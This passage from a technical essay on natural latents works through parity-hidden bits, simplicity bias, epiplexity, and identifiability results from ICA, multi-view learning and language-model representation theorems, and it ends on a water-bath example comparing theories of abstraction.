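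The theorem applies only when the density is smooth, the summary is continuous, and the range of possible readings doesn't depend on θ. If readings are spread evenly between 0 and θ, the range does depend on θ, and the largest reading is a sufficient statistic of fixed size even though the distribution is not an exponential family. Even a smooth distribution with a fixed range may have no small summary. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and preserving everything a sample reveals about its centre requires keeping every reading. The theorem describes what a world with small summaries must look like, but it doesn't explain why ours has them. A gas has them because collisions conserve energy and scramble almost everything else.

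Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick offered a broader explanation in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017), which is that the energy functions of physics are usually polynomials of low order, typically between 2 and 4, and most interactions are local. A table of probabilities for 1,000 binary variables would need about 2^1,000 entries. A quadratic energy function of the same variables has only 500,500 second-order terms, and 1,999 of those remain if the variables form a line and interact only with their neighbours. A small neural network can represent such a function.

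That argument covers the laws better than their consequences. Rule 30 is as local as a law can be, yet the networks failed to compute its state after 48 steps. Noise is a good candidate for explaining why the latents people use are rarely that complex. Suppose each of 1,000 binary readings has a 1% chance of being wrong. The errors barely change the number of 1s, but they almost completely randomize its parity (whether it is odd or even), whose correlation with the true value falls to 0.98^1,000, or about two billionths. Noise therefore tends to remove latents that depend on exact combinations of many parts and to leave sums and averages, so redundant latents in nature are usually easy to compute.

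It does not favour low dimension in the same way. Two copies of the same edition of a novel share its entire text, which is an almost exact natural latent with hundreds of thousands of characters. Based on intuitions from physics, Wentworth for a time treated shared deterministic constraints as practically implying low-dimensional summaries, but he later conceded that this was arguably not true in general. He also hoped to use a generalised version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem to show that redundant information follows exponential families, but his proof failed, and he came to think it 80% likely that the claim itself was false.

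### Hiding a bit in a parity

Synthetic data can be free of noise, so an exact combination of many parts can survive in them. The designer can hide the coin from the notebook example as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin and call the result L.
2. Give each observable n binary readings, and choose k positions, the same in every observable.
3. Fill every position at random except the last of the k.
4. Set that last reading so that the number of 1s in the k positions is odd if L is 1 and even if L is 0.

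With k = 3 and L = 1, for example, the three readings could be 1, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1. All three together determine L, but any two are just independent coin tosses. Each observable contains the whole parity and so determines L, unlike in the earlier encryption example, where the message was split across two observables.

Changing k does not change any entropy. If we replace the last of the k readings with the parity of all k, we get the version with k = 1, in which L is itself one of the readings. This replacement is reversible and acts on each observable separately, so it preserves every entropy and every mutual information between observables. For every k, H(L|Xi) = 0 and I(X1;X2|L) = 0, so L is an exact natural latent. The observables always have n bits each and share exactly one bit of information.

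But finding L gets much harder. A learner who has identified seven of eight positions predicts no better than one who has identified none, so the learner can't find the positions one at a time by checking whether predictions improve. The table shows how many sets of positions are possible when each observable has 32 readings, and what happens if readings can be wrong.

| Readings in the parity (k) | Possible sets of positions | Uncertainty about L, no errors (bits) | Uncertainty about L, 1% of readings wrong (bits) |
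|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 496 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 35,960 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 10,518,300 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 601,080,390 | 0 | 0.58 |

The last column shows that if a designer adds noise to the readings, raising k also reduces redundancy, so the experiment no longer isolates simplicity. The designer can avoid this by adding the noise earlier, giving each observable its own unreliable copy of L and then encoding that copy in an exact parity. If each copy is wrong with probability e, the uncertainty about L is h(e) bits for every k, so the designer can set redundancy with e and difficulty with k.

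The case k = 1 is also not quite comparable to the others. A network receives the readings individually, and when k = 1, L is written openly and explains all the dependence among them. When k is 2 or more, the readings within each observable must still satisfy the parity rule once L is known, which leaves one bit of dependence per observable. This amount is the same for k = 2 and k = 16, so comparing those two is fairer.

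Someone who knows the positions can compute L with k − 1 operations. Finding the positions is also easy with the right method. Each error-free example gives a linear equation about them, and a few dozen examples are usually enough to solve for them. But parity is hard for networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's settings in whatever direction reduces its errors and doesn't solve equations in this way. How hard something is to learn therefore depends on the kind of learner.

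### Textures with the same brightness

The same method works for images. Imagine two kinds of fabric, drawn as rows of black and white pixels. In an easy version, one fabric is 70% black and the other 30% black, so average brightness is enough to tell them apart. In a harder version, both fabrics are half black and have the same average brightness, but each pixel matches the one before it 70% of the time in one fabric and 30% of the time in the other. Streaks average about 3.3 pixels long in the first fabric and 1.4 in the second.

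The two versions contain the same information, provided that each row starts with one random pixel. To convert the easy version into the hard one, a designer reads each later black pixel as "same as the last" and each later white pixel as "different", and this step can be reversed. In either version, a reader can identify the fabric from a patch with 101 such pixels with an error rate of about one in 75,000, as with the 101 notebooks. The fabric is therefore an almost exact natural latent between patches in both versions, which differ only in how hard the fabric is to identify.

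In 1978 the vision researcher Béla Julesz and two colleagues studied more difficult textures, which have identical statistics for every group of three pixels. One way to make a pair is to fill the top row and left column at random, then choose the other pixels so that every two-by-two block has an even number of black pixels in one texture and an odd number in the other. Any three pixels are as random as coin tosses in both, so only groups of four or more can distinguish the textures. People can still tell the even texture from random noise at a glance, because it contains conspicuous rectangles.

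A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, should also have an advantage with both kinds of texture, since the informative pixels are next to each other. If the designer scattered those pixels across the image, the information would be the same, but the network would lose its advantage.

### Information for a bounded observer

Ordinary entropy doesn't reflect these differences because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Yilun Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead fixes a set of predictors the observer can use, then measures how much better the best of them does when given the data. For a predictor that can only add up weighted readings, the coin provides 1 bit of usable information when k = 1 and none when k is 2 or more. For a predictor that can compute any parity, it provides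 1 bit for every k.

Finzi and colleagues divide the information in a data set into a structured part and a random part. They consider every program P that can calculate the probability of the data, and generate samples, within a time limit T. They choose the program that minimises

length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the number of bits needed to write the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using it. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy.

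A pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a much longer string, shows why the time limit matters. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, the string's ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the string, while the epiplexity stays close to a constant. Such an observer can't distinguish the string from noise and has almost nothing to learn from it. Of the three cellular automata, rule 30 behaved like this. Rule 15 had little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity, and rule 54 had high epiplexity.

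The formal definition would barely distinguish an easy parity from a hard one. With 32 readings, specifying the positions takes about 5 bits for k = 1 and 23 bits for k = 8, and both programs run quickly. The definition limits how long a program can run, but not how long it takes to find. Finzi and colleagues note that the definition could be restricted to models that a given training procedure can reach. Their simpler practical estimate, the area under a network's loss curve above its final value, already depends on what the network learns. If a network never discovered the parity, its loss curve would be flat, so the estimate would treat the shared bit as noise.

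A designer who wants a latent L that is hard to compute even for someone who knows the rule needs a one-way permutation. This is a one-to-one function f that is easy to compute but that cryptographers believe no fast program can reverse. Some properties of an input s are practically impossible to guess from f(s). The designer picks one of these properties and draws two inputs, s1 and s2, that both have it if L is 1 and both lack it if L is 0. She publishes f(s1) and f(s2) as the observables. Each observable determines L, and the two are independent given L, so L is an exact natural latent. But no fast learner could tell the pair from two unrelated random strings, so a theory based only on entropy cannot fully explain which latents learners share.

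A learner's prior information can matter as much as its computing power. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. Similarly, a parity is no longer hard to find if the training text includes a description of the data set that lists the parity's positions.

### Predictive value against ease of extraction

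From 2020 onwards, several groups tested whether networks use the most informative feature of their data or the easiest one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained a five-layer network to predict a label from 32-bit strings. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, and the other half contained a harder one based on xor. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on the easy one, although an ideal predictor would have followed the harder one whenever the two disagreed.

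They also trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features predicted the label perfectly. The networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. The same order held for how easily the researchers could extract the features from untrained networks.

Hermann and Lampinen's most relevant result for convergence is that separately trained networks can solve the same task and still be less similar when the feature is harder. They measured similarity as the correlation between the networks' patterns of distances between images. It was 0.62 for networks trained to recognise shape, 0.41 for those trained on texture, the harder task, and 0.62 for untrained networks. A network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled one trained on the easy feature alone, so a high similarity score may be weak evidence that two networks share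 the harder latents.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. In the simplest coordinate, one class had positive values and the other negative. In the more complex coordinates, called slabs, the classes alternated across five or seven regions. Each coordinate alone determined the label. When a network was trained on one simple coordinate and 249 complex ones, scrambling all the complex coordinates had no effect on its ability to separate the classes, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

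The label in this data set is an exact natural latent, because every coordinate determines it and the coordinates are independent given the label. The network learned the latent but read it from only one of the 250 coordinates.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, so a network using it alone could get at most 95% right. The other coordinates, all seven-region slabs, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and got 94% to 95% of new examples right. With that coordinate removed, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100%. This is strong evidence that ease of extraction can outweigh redundancy, at least in classification.

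"Easy" meant something different in each of these experiments. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier researchers used partly artificial data because they had no general definition of a feature. Their own definition uses the dimension of the input space on which a network's output depends, which is closer to the first meaning of "simple" than to the third.

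In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied how often a feature indicates the right label (its predictivity) separately from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). They generated two features for each example, each a single number, and embedded them in a list of 100 numbers. To make one feature more available, they multiplied it by a larger constant or passed the other through extra layers of a random network. Multiplying by a constant is reversible, so it leaves the information unchanged, as the parity construction does.

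When a less accurate feature was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on a feature that was right 90% of the time. This bias grew with the depth of the network and was much weaker in linear networks. Hermann and colleagues used some approximations to derive a rule for the direction of the bias in very wide networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to a feature that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time if the first feature's amplification is at least 24% greater. The rule doesn't give the size of the bias, which may be tiny near that threshold.

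Hermann and colleagues' experiments with pictures are harder to interpret. They made a feature more available by drawing it larger, but a larger object also appears in more patches of the image, so it is more redundant. They also count replicating a feature as a form of amplification. The parity and fabric constructions avoid this problem because they leave the redundancy between patches unchanged.

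Availability can also be hard to measure separately from predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a misleading feature rose as its correlation with the true label increased. When a data set contained two misleading features, the measure could miss the one the network learned later. A designer should therefore set a latent's difficulty in advance, for example with k, rather than infer it from a trained network.

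### Which latent, or only when?

These results seem to show that simplicity decides which features a network uses, but networks may instead learn simple features first and would eventually learn the complex ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) summarises several studies in which networks learned simple functions before more complex ones. The networks that Shai and colleagues trained on five combined processes also started with simpler beliefs and sometimes expanded them later.

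Whether a network learns a complex feature depends largely on how much that feature can still improve its predictions once it has learned the simple one. In the experiment with 249 complex coordinates, they could add almost nothing, because the simple coordinate already gave perfect answers. When the simple coordinate was uninformative for 10% of examples, the slabs could have removed another 0.1 bits of uncertainty per example. But the networks got 98% to 99.9% of their training examples right, so they had apparently memorised most of the ambiguous ones. A network trained on new examples at every step can't reduce its errors by memorising, so it would gain more from learning the slabs.

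A classifier that can read the label from one easy coordinate doesn't need the others. A network that had to predict every coordinate would still benefit from learning the slabs, because knowing the label rules out some of the values each coordinate could take. Language models are trained to predict their data rather than classify it, so the classification experiments probably overstate how often these models ignore complex latents completely.

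A latent that a network learns late may take up less of its representation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), networks learned to output several features of the same input, such as the colour, texture and shape of objects. Simpler features and those learned earlier accounted for more of the variation in the networks' activity, even when the networks output all the features equally well. A researcher who looked only at the largest patterns of activity could wrongly conclude that a complex latent was missing.

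A designer could test the timing by planting two independent coins in the same data, one in a parity of two readings and the other in a parity of eight. Learning the first would not reduce the benefit of learning the second, so any difference in when the network learned them would be due to difficulty alone. If training time grew in proportion to the number of possible sets of positions, a network that found the first coin in a minute would need about two weeks to find the second. A coin in a parity of sixteen readings would take more than two years, and most training runs would end before the network found it.

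## Why can real-world latents be identified from data, and how can that be switched off?

A network may take years to find a coin hidden in a parity of sixteen readings, even though a modest number of examples is enough to determine it. Conversely, a latent can be easy to compute even when no amount of data would settle some choice about it, such as where to put its axes.

### What there is to recover

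A physicist can record how hot a gas is as its temperature T, as 1/T or as T³. Each of these numbers determines the others. The theorems of Wentworth and Lorell guarantee only that two natural latents for the same observables determine each other in this way, so they give no reason to prefer temperature to its inverse.

A latent with several coordinates can be described in even more ways. We can describe a cup's position on a table by its distances from two adjacent edges, or by its distance and direction from one corner. Identifiability theorems differ in how many of these descriptions they treat as equivalent. The weakest useful kind of identifiability is block identifiability, which *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) defines as recovering all and only the information in a group of latents. The learned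 group is then h(c), where c is the true group and h is some invertible function.

| What the data determine | Changes still allowed | For the cup |
|---|---|---|
| The information in the group | Any invertible function of the whole group | Any code that gives the position |
| The group up to a linear map | Rotating, stretching and slanting the axes | Distances along any two directions |
| Each coordinate separately | Reordering, and any invertible rescaling of each one | Distance from each edge, even on an uneven scale |
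| Each coordinate up to order, sign and scale | Reordering, reversing and changing units | Distance from each edge, in any units |

If a latent has a finite list of values, only its labels are arbitrary.

### Two exact records are enough

When each observable determines the latent exactly, a learner can find the latent from the joint probability table alone. The table splits into blocks, and *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) gives a simple way to find them. The learner starts at any cell with non-zero probability, moves to any other such cell in the same row or column, and continues until it can reach no new cells. The cells visited form one block, and the block's label is one value of the largest redund.

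For the two-bit strings that share their first bit, these moves lead from the cell where both strings are 00 to every other possible cell where both start with 0, but never to a cell where both start with 1. The procedure requires no assumptions about how many values the latent has or how the data arose.

It does require exact probabilities. The two notebooks that are each wrong 1% of the time occasionally disagree, which is enough to join their whole table into a single block. Someone who compares only twenty entries has a 67% chance of seeing no disagreements and finding two blocks. A thousand entries will include about twenty disagreements, and the learner must decide whether they are rare enough to ignore.

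### Three noisy records

With two noisy notebooks, a general model of the hidden coin has five unknown parameters but only three equations. A third notebook adds two parameters, for a total of seven. There are then also seven equations, because the three entries have eight possible combinations and their probabilities must add up to 1.

The calculation is easiest if the coin is fair and each notebook is equally likely to be wrong about heads and tails. Suppose the three notebooks are wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. A learner who doesn't know these rates can see that the first and second notebooks disagree 26% of the time, the first and third 34%, and the second and third 38%.

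Doubling each disagreement rate and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Because the errors are independent, each of these numbers is the product of 1 − 2e for the two notebooks involved, where e is a notebook's error rate. So for the first notebook,

(1 − 2e1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

This gives an error rate of 10%, or 90% with the labels swapped. From the first two notebooks alone, the learner would know only the product 0.48, which many pairs of error rates fit. Engineers rate atomic clocks in a similar way, comparing three at a time because they have no perfect clock to check them against.

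The learner has now identified the model but not the result of each toss. Even with all three notebooks, the best guess about a toss is wrong 9.8% of the time, so the coin is identifiable but not redundant.

A latent can be unidentifiable even when the data provide more equations than the model has parameters. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, describe a model with one three-valued latent and four binary observables. It has 14 parameters and the data provide 15 equations, but the equations are redundant enough that infinitely many parameter settings produce the same data.

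In the 1970s Joseph Kruskal proved a more reliable condition for three observables that are independent given the latent. For each observable, write a table with one row for each value of the latent, listing the probabilities of the possible readings. The observable's Kruskal rank, I, is the largest number for which every group of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the group is a weighted sum of the others. If the latent has r values, all of which can occur, the data determine the model up to relabelling whenever

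I1 + I2 + I3 ≥ 2r + 2

For the notebooks, r is 2. Each notebook has a Kruskal rank of 2 because its entries have different probabilities after heads and after tails. The three ranks add up to 6, which is exactly what the condition requires. If someone fills the third notebook with random digits, its two rows become identical and its rank falls to 1. The total is then 5, so the condition fails, and the learner can infer no more than it could from two notebooks.

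Allman and colleagues extended this result to more observables by combining them into three groups. For p binary observables, it is enough that

p ≥ 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. A latent with 1,000 values therefore needs 21 yes-or-no readings. The result is generic, which means that it can fail for special settings of the model, but someone who picked the settings at random would have no chance of hitting one. This explains why biologists could use such models for decades to classify bacteria, even though the models are not identifiable for every setting. The proof assumes that the learner knows r. Cui and Xu made a much weaker assumption about the latents, which is why exact identifiability failed almost everywhere in their models.

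The same method works for sequences. In Mess3, the process on which Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the previous, current and next symbols are independent given the current hidden state. Each has a Kruskal rank of 3, so the total is 9, and Kruskal's condition requires only 8 for three hidden states. The joint distribution of three consecutive symbols is therefore enough to determine the rules of the process, although no sequence of future symbols determines the current state exactly.

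Everyday latents usually leave far more than three records. A cup affects millions of photons, the fingers of anyone who touches it and the sound it makes on the table. Averaging over so many records makes the cup's position redundant, and cross-checking them makes the model identifiable, so redundancy and identifiability tend to occur together in nature. A designer can separate them with three notebooks that are each wrong 30% of the time. Each notebook reveals little about the coin, but together they identify the model. Removing the third notebook makes the model unidentifiable, but the coin still mediates between the other two and is exactly as redundant across them as before.

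### A latent with no axes

A designer can also build a latent that is redundant and a mediator but has coordinates that nobody can identify:

1. Draw two independent numbers, z1 and z2, from a standard normal distribution, and treat them as a point on a plane.
2. Give each observable its own copy of the point, adding small independent normal errors that are equally large in both coordinates.
3. Rotate every copy through the same secret angle.

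The probability density of the point is proportional to exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. A learner can estimate the point accurately from any copy, and the copies are independent given the point. But the data contain no information about the secret angle, so the learner cannot determine which directions were originally z1 and z2. The velocities of molecules in a gas at equilibrium have the same symmetry, so a physicist can choose any axes for them.

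The errors must be equally large in both coordinates. If the copies recorded z1 more accurately than z2, the learner could identify z1 as the direction in which the copies agree best.

To make the axes identifiable, the designer adds a step before the rotation, replacing each noisy coordinate with its percentile (the fraction of values below it). This spreads the coordinates evenly between 0 and 1, so the points fill a square whose sides still show the axes after rotation. Like the parity encoding, this step is reversible within each observable, so it doesn't change the mutual information between any observables. The two versions differ in whether the axes are identifiable, but not in how redundant the latent is or how well it mediates.

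Independent component analysis (ICA) can find the axes of the square. It recovers independent sources from mixtures, such as separate voices from several microphones. When the mixing is linear and reversible, ICA works as long as at most one source has a normal distribution. If identifiability drives convergence, networks trained on the square version should learn the same axes, while networks trained on the round version should learn the same plane but not the same axes. If the latter did learn the same axes, the cause would have to be something else they share, such as their design.

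### When the mixing can be nonlinear

The square reveals its axes only to a learner who knows that the mixing is linear. If the mixing can be any smooth reversible function, there are infinitely many sets of independent sources that fit the data, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains. One way to construct a rival set starts from the correct coordinates of the square:

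1. Stretch each coordinate reversibly until it has a normal distribution.
2. Rotate the resulting round cloud by 45 degrees.
3. Reverse the stretching, so that the points fill a square again.

The new coordinates are independent of each other and have the same distribution as the original two, but each depends on both originals. A model that uses the new coordinates and undoes these steps before producing the data makes the same predictions as one that uses the originals.

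Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour, changes only one of its coordinates. For any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many alternative sets of factors mix all the originals together and fit the data equally well. A representation learned from the data alone cannot be disentangled with respect to both the original factors and an alternative set.

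They also tested how much this matters in practice by training more than 12,000 networks. They used six training methods, each at six strengths and with 50 random seeds per strength, on seven sets of pictures with known factors. Each network learned to compress a picture into ten numbers and reconstruct the picture from them. The researchers then scored how well these numbers separated the factors.

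The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. Settings that worked well on one data set and measure matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 55% of the time on another data set and measure.

The scores compare each network with the designer's factors, not with the other networks. But networks whose scores differ so widely cannot all have learned the same coordinates, even though they had the same data and basic design. This is good evidence that networks can converge on the same information without converging on the same coordinates.

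Latents may still be easier to identify from natural data than the theorem suggests. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure in how the real world produces data. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) proposes one such structure, in which each source influences the mixing independently of the others. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), this assumption rules out one well-known family of false solutions, but nobody has proved it is enough for full identifiability.

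### Time stamps and other labels

Another solution is to give the learner extra information about each example, such as its time or location. Moving a cup around a room changes its position but not its colour, and a learner given the video frames in order can use this difference to separate position from colour. In nonlinear ICA, such labels can restore identifiability if the sources are independent given the label and their distributions vary enough between labels.

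A designer can add this kind of information to the round cloud by marking each example "A" if z1 is more than 0.67 away from zero and "B" otherwise, which splits the examples about in half. The points marked "B" form a strip along the z2 axis, which reveals both axes. If the designer then shuffles the marks among the examples, the strip disappears and the axes are unidentifiable again. The observables share the same information throughout because adding or shuffling marks doesn't change them.

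If the designer instead drew the examples from two differently stretched clouds, removing the labels would not fully switch off identifiability. The combined cloud would not be perfectly round, so a learner who knew that the mixing was linear could still find the axes from its shape.

Real data sets rarely have labels for every factor. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) showed that a learner needs far fewer environments if it recovers only the concepts of interest. An environment here is a data set filtered for particular concepts. One might contain all kinds of pictures, and another mostly pictures of dark red objects. Under the paper's assumptions, recovering n concepts takes about n + 2 environments, whereas most earlier guarantees required about as many as the data have latent dimensions. For five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the number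 falls from about 1,000 to about seven. The theory assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in some underlying representation, so it is a poor test of whether learners would represent concepts that way.

### Factors that are correlated

Natural factors are often correlated, as height and weight are in people. Suppose z1 and z2 are still normally distributed, each with variance 1, but now have a correlation of 0.5. The round cloud becomes an ellipse, with a variance of 1.5 along its long axis and 0.5 along its short one. A learner that rotates the axes until the coordinates are independent will always find the same two coordinates, the sum and the difference of the factors. For height and weight, these would be something like overall size and slimness.

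In Nelson and colleagues' terms, the result is statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable. Every run converges on the same coordinates, but they are not the designer's. Correlation can therefore separate convergence among learners from recovery of the designer's latents. The point itself is still almost perfectly redundant and still mediates between its copies.

A learner can sometimes recover latent factors even when they are correlated. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) considers data from several domains that share the same linear mixing, where each factor has a different scale in each domain. If the scales vary enough, a learner can recover the factors up to their order, scale and sign. A designer of synthetic data can therefore keep the correlation fixed and control identifiability by changing how much the scales vary between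 domains.

### What several views have in common

Many modern image networks learn by comparing two altered versions, or views, of the same picture, perhaps with different crops or colours. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' model, the views share some latents, called content, and may differ in others, called style. Training pushes the network to give both views the same output while keeping its outputs as varied as possible across pictures.

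They proved that this training identifies the content as a block, even if the latents are correlated or content influences style. The theorem assumes that the process that turns latents into pictures is smooth and reversible, that every style variable has some chance of changing, and that the network outputs exactly as many numbers as there are content variables. It also assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

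Content is redundant by construction, but it need not be a mediator. In one simulation, each style variable had a 25% chance of staying the same, and otherwise its new value was centred on the old one, so the two views also shared information about style. The network still kept all the content (R² = 1.00) and almost none of the style (R² = 0.06). This kind of training favours the largest redund, whereas training to predict the next symbol rewards sufficiency. The evidence for a preference is limited, though, because the network had only enough outputs for the content.

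When style depended on content, R² for style rose to 0.80. The network could predict style from content, so a high score doesn't show that it represented style separately.

The researchers also tested networks on rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, such as teapots and dragons. When the views differed only by small crops, the network recorded the background colour perfectly (1.00) but almost nothing about which object it was (0.14). Adding random colour changes reversed this, with 1.00 for the object and 0.02 for the background. A small crop may cut off most of an object, so the object was not always recoverable from both views. Even so, the choice of views has a large effect on what a network learns, and two networks may agree only because they had similar views.

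More views can split a shared block into separate latents. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proved that a learner can recover the information shared by any subset of views, up to a smooth reversible function. Suppose one sensor responds to latents a and b, another to b and c, and a third to a and c. Each pair of sensors shares exactly one latent, so the learner can recover all three latents separately. If the designer removes the third sensor, the remaining two share only b.

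Later theorems strengthen this result. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a learner can separate individual latents even when only some types of data share them. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) covers any number of views but recovers only the shared space. It also requires the shared latents to be independent of those private to each view.

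Many of these theorems assume redundancy. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) reviews results in which any single view determines the common factor. It reports no identifiability theory or algorithm for the case where only the views together determine the factor, as when one view contains a key and another contains an encrypted message. Kruskal's theorem shows that redundancy is not always necessary, but the theorem applies to latents with finitely many values.

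### Theorems about language models

A language model's final layer turns the preceding text, x, into a list of numbers f(x). The model also has a list g(y) for every possible next token y (a word or part of a word). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). If two such models have lists of the same length and give exactly the same probabilities, then f in one is a linear transformation of f in the other. This requires the lists in one of the models to vary in every available direction, which is called a diversity condition. The networks can otherwise have different architectures.

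The theorem guarantees convergence only up to a linear map, so it does not determine any axes. It also applies only to models whose predictions are identical, which separately trained models never are. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models that make almost identical predictions but have representations that are far from linearly related. The paper measures closeness by KL divergence, the average loss in log-probability from using one model's predictions in place of the other's. KL divergence gives little weight to very unlikely tokens, so models can differ greatly in how they represent those tokens and still count as close.

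*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, are close enough, their final-layer representations must be approximately linearly related. A small KL divergence between the models also guarantees this if no token has a probability below some limit τ, but this guarantee is very weak because the squared distance between logits can be as much as 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

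Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference by training student networks to imitate a teacher on synthetic data and images. Students trained to match the teacher's logits had representations closer to the teacher's than students trained to minimise the KL divergence. The logit-matching students also preserved more of the concepts that a linear map could read from the teacher. Since ordinary training is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence from the data, good predictions alone do not guarantee that two language models share a representation.

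Nelson and colleagues proved that representations in earlier layers are nearly identifiable if the later layers neither stretch nor squash distances too much. If the later layers squash two different internal states into almost the same output, it is hard to tell from that output which state the network was in.

All these results concern agreement between models. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) tried to connect a model's representation to the latents that generated the text. They assume that hidden, discrete concepts generate both the context and the next token, and that the context and token are independent given the concepts, which makes the concepts a mediator. By their theorem, f(x) is then approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context. This requires that tokens vary enough in what they imply about the concepts,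 and that the context and token together nearly determine the concepts. They report that tests on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families were consistent with the theorem.

The assumptions are demanding. The diversity condition requires the final layer to have one number for every combination of concept values, so a layer with 4,096 numbers can satisfy it for at most twelve independent yes-or-no concepts.

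The approximation can also fail when the next token is only weakly related to a concept. Suppose a concept is present or absent, and the next token matches it 70% of the time. As the context makes the concept more certain, the log-odds of the concept grow without limit, but the log-odds of the token can never exceed ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model's output therefore cannot be a linear function of the concept's log-probability. If the next token reveals the concept by itself, the linear relation is exact. So even for language models, the simplest case for identifying a latent is when it is redundant.

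## Why do rival theories of abstraction agree on natural data?

A latent that every observable reveals is easy to identify, and rival theories of abstraction tend to agree on it. Five of these theories are specific enough to apply to a single data set: natural latents, causal states, the information bottleneck, minimum description length and condensation.

### Three students and a water bath

Each morning, a technician sets a water bath to a whole number of degrees from 20 to 27 °C, using each of the eight settings equally often. Three students each take 100 readings with a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Each student's batch of readings is one observable, and the setting is the latent L, which has 3 bits of entropy.

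The average of a batch has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, so rounding it to the nearest degree gives the wrong setting less than once in a million mornings. A batch contains about 540 bits, 3 about the setting and 537 about the errors. After seeing the batch, an observer has about 0.000002 bits of uncertainty left about the setting.

The setting is therefore an exact mediator and very nearly a redund. Wentworth and Lorell's inequality implies that any other exact mediator leaves at most five millionths of a bit of uncertainty about the setting. Any rule that selects a mediator must then select one that contains the setting, so these rules can differ only in what else the selected mediator contains.

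Strictly defined, two batches share a causal state only if they give exactly the same predictions about the other students' readings. Batches with different averages never do, so the causal state of the first student's batch keeps the whole average, which has about 12 bits of entropy. But whether the average is 22.1 or 22.2, the chance that the setting is not 22 is less than one in a trillion. A learner that merges states with such similar predictions ends up with eight states, one per setting.

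Exact redundancy fails in the opposite way. Because the errors have no upper limit, any combination of batches can occur, so the largest exact redund is a constant, which carries 0 bits. The other exact definition gives 12 bits, and the approximate versions of both give 3.

The information bottleneck chooses a summary T of the first batch that minimises

I(X1;T) − β I(T;X2)

where β is how much a bit of prediction is worth compared with a bit of memory. Suppose, for simplicity, that each batch determined the setting exactly. T could help to predict the second batch only through what it contained about L, so I(T;X2) would equal I(T;L). T would also use at least that much memory, so the whole quantity could not be less than (1 − β) × I(T;L). If β is greater than 1, this is lowest when T contains all 3 bits about the setting, and T = L reaches the minimum. In the real data, the answer changes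 noticeably only for the rare batches whose average falls near a half-degree.

Minimum description length favours the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data, including the values of its latents. Describing the three batches separately takes 3 × 540 = 1,620 bits. Stating the setting and then the errors takes 3 + 3 × 537 = 1,614 bits. But copying out the first batch and using it to predict the other two also takes 540 + 537 + 537 = 1,614 bits. Bob did the same with the gas, and the total length gives no reason to prefer Alice's latent to his.

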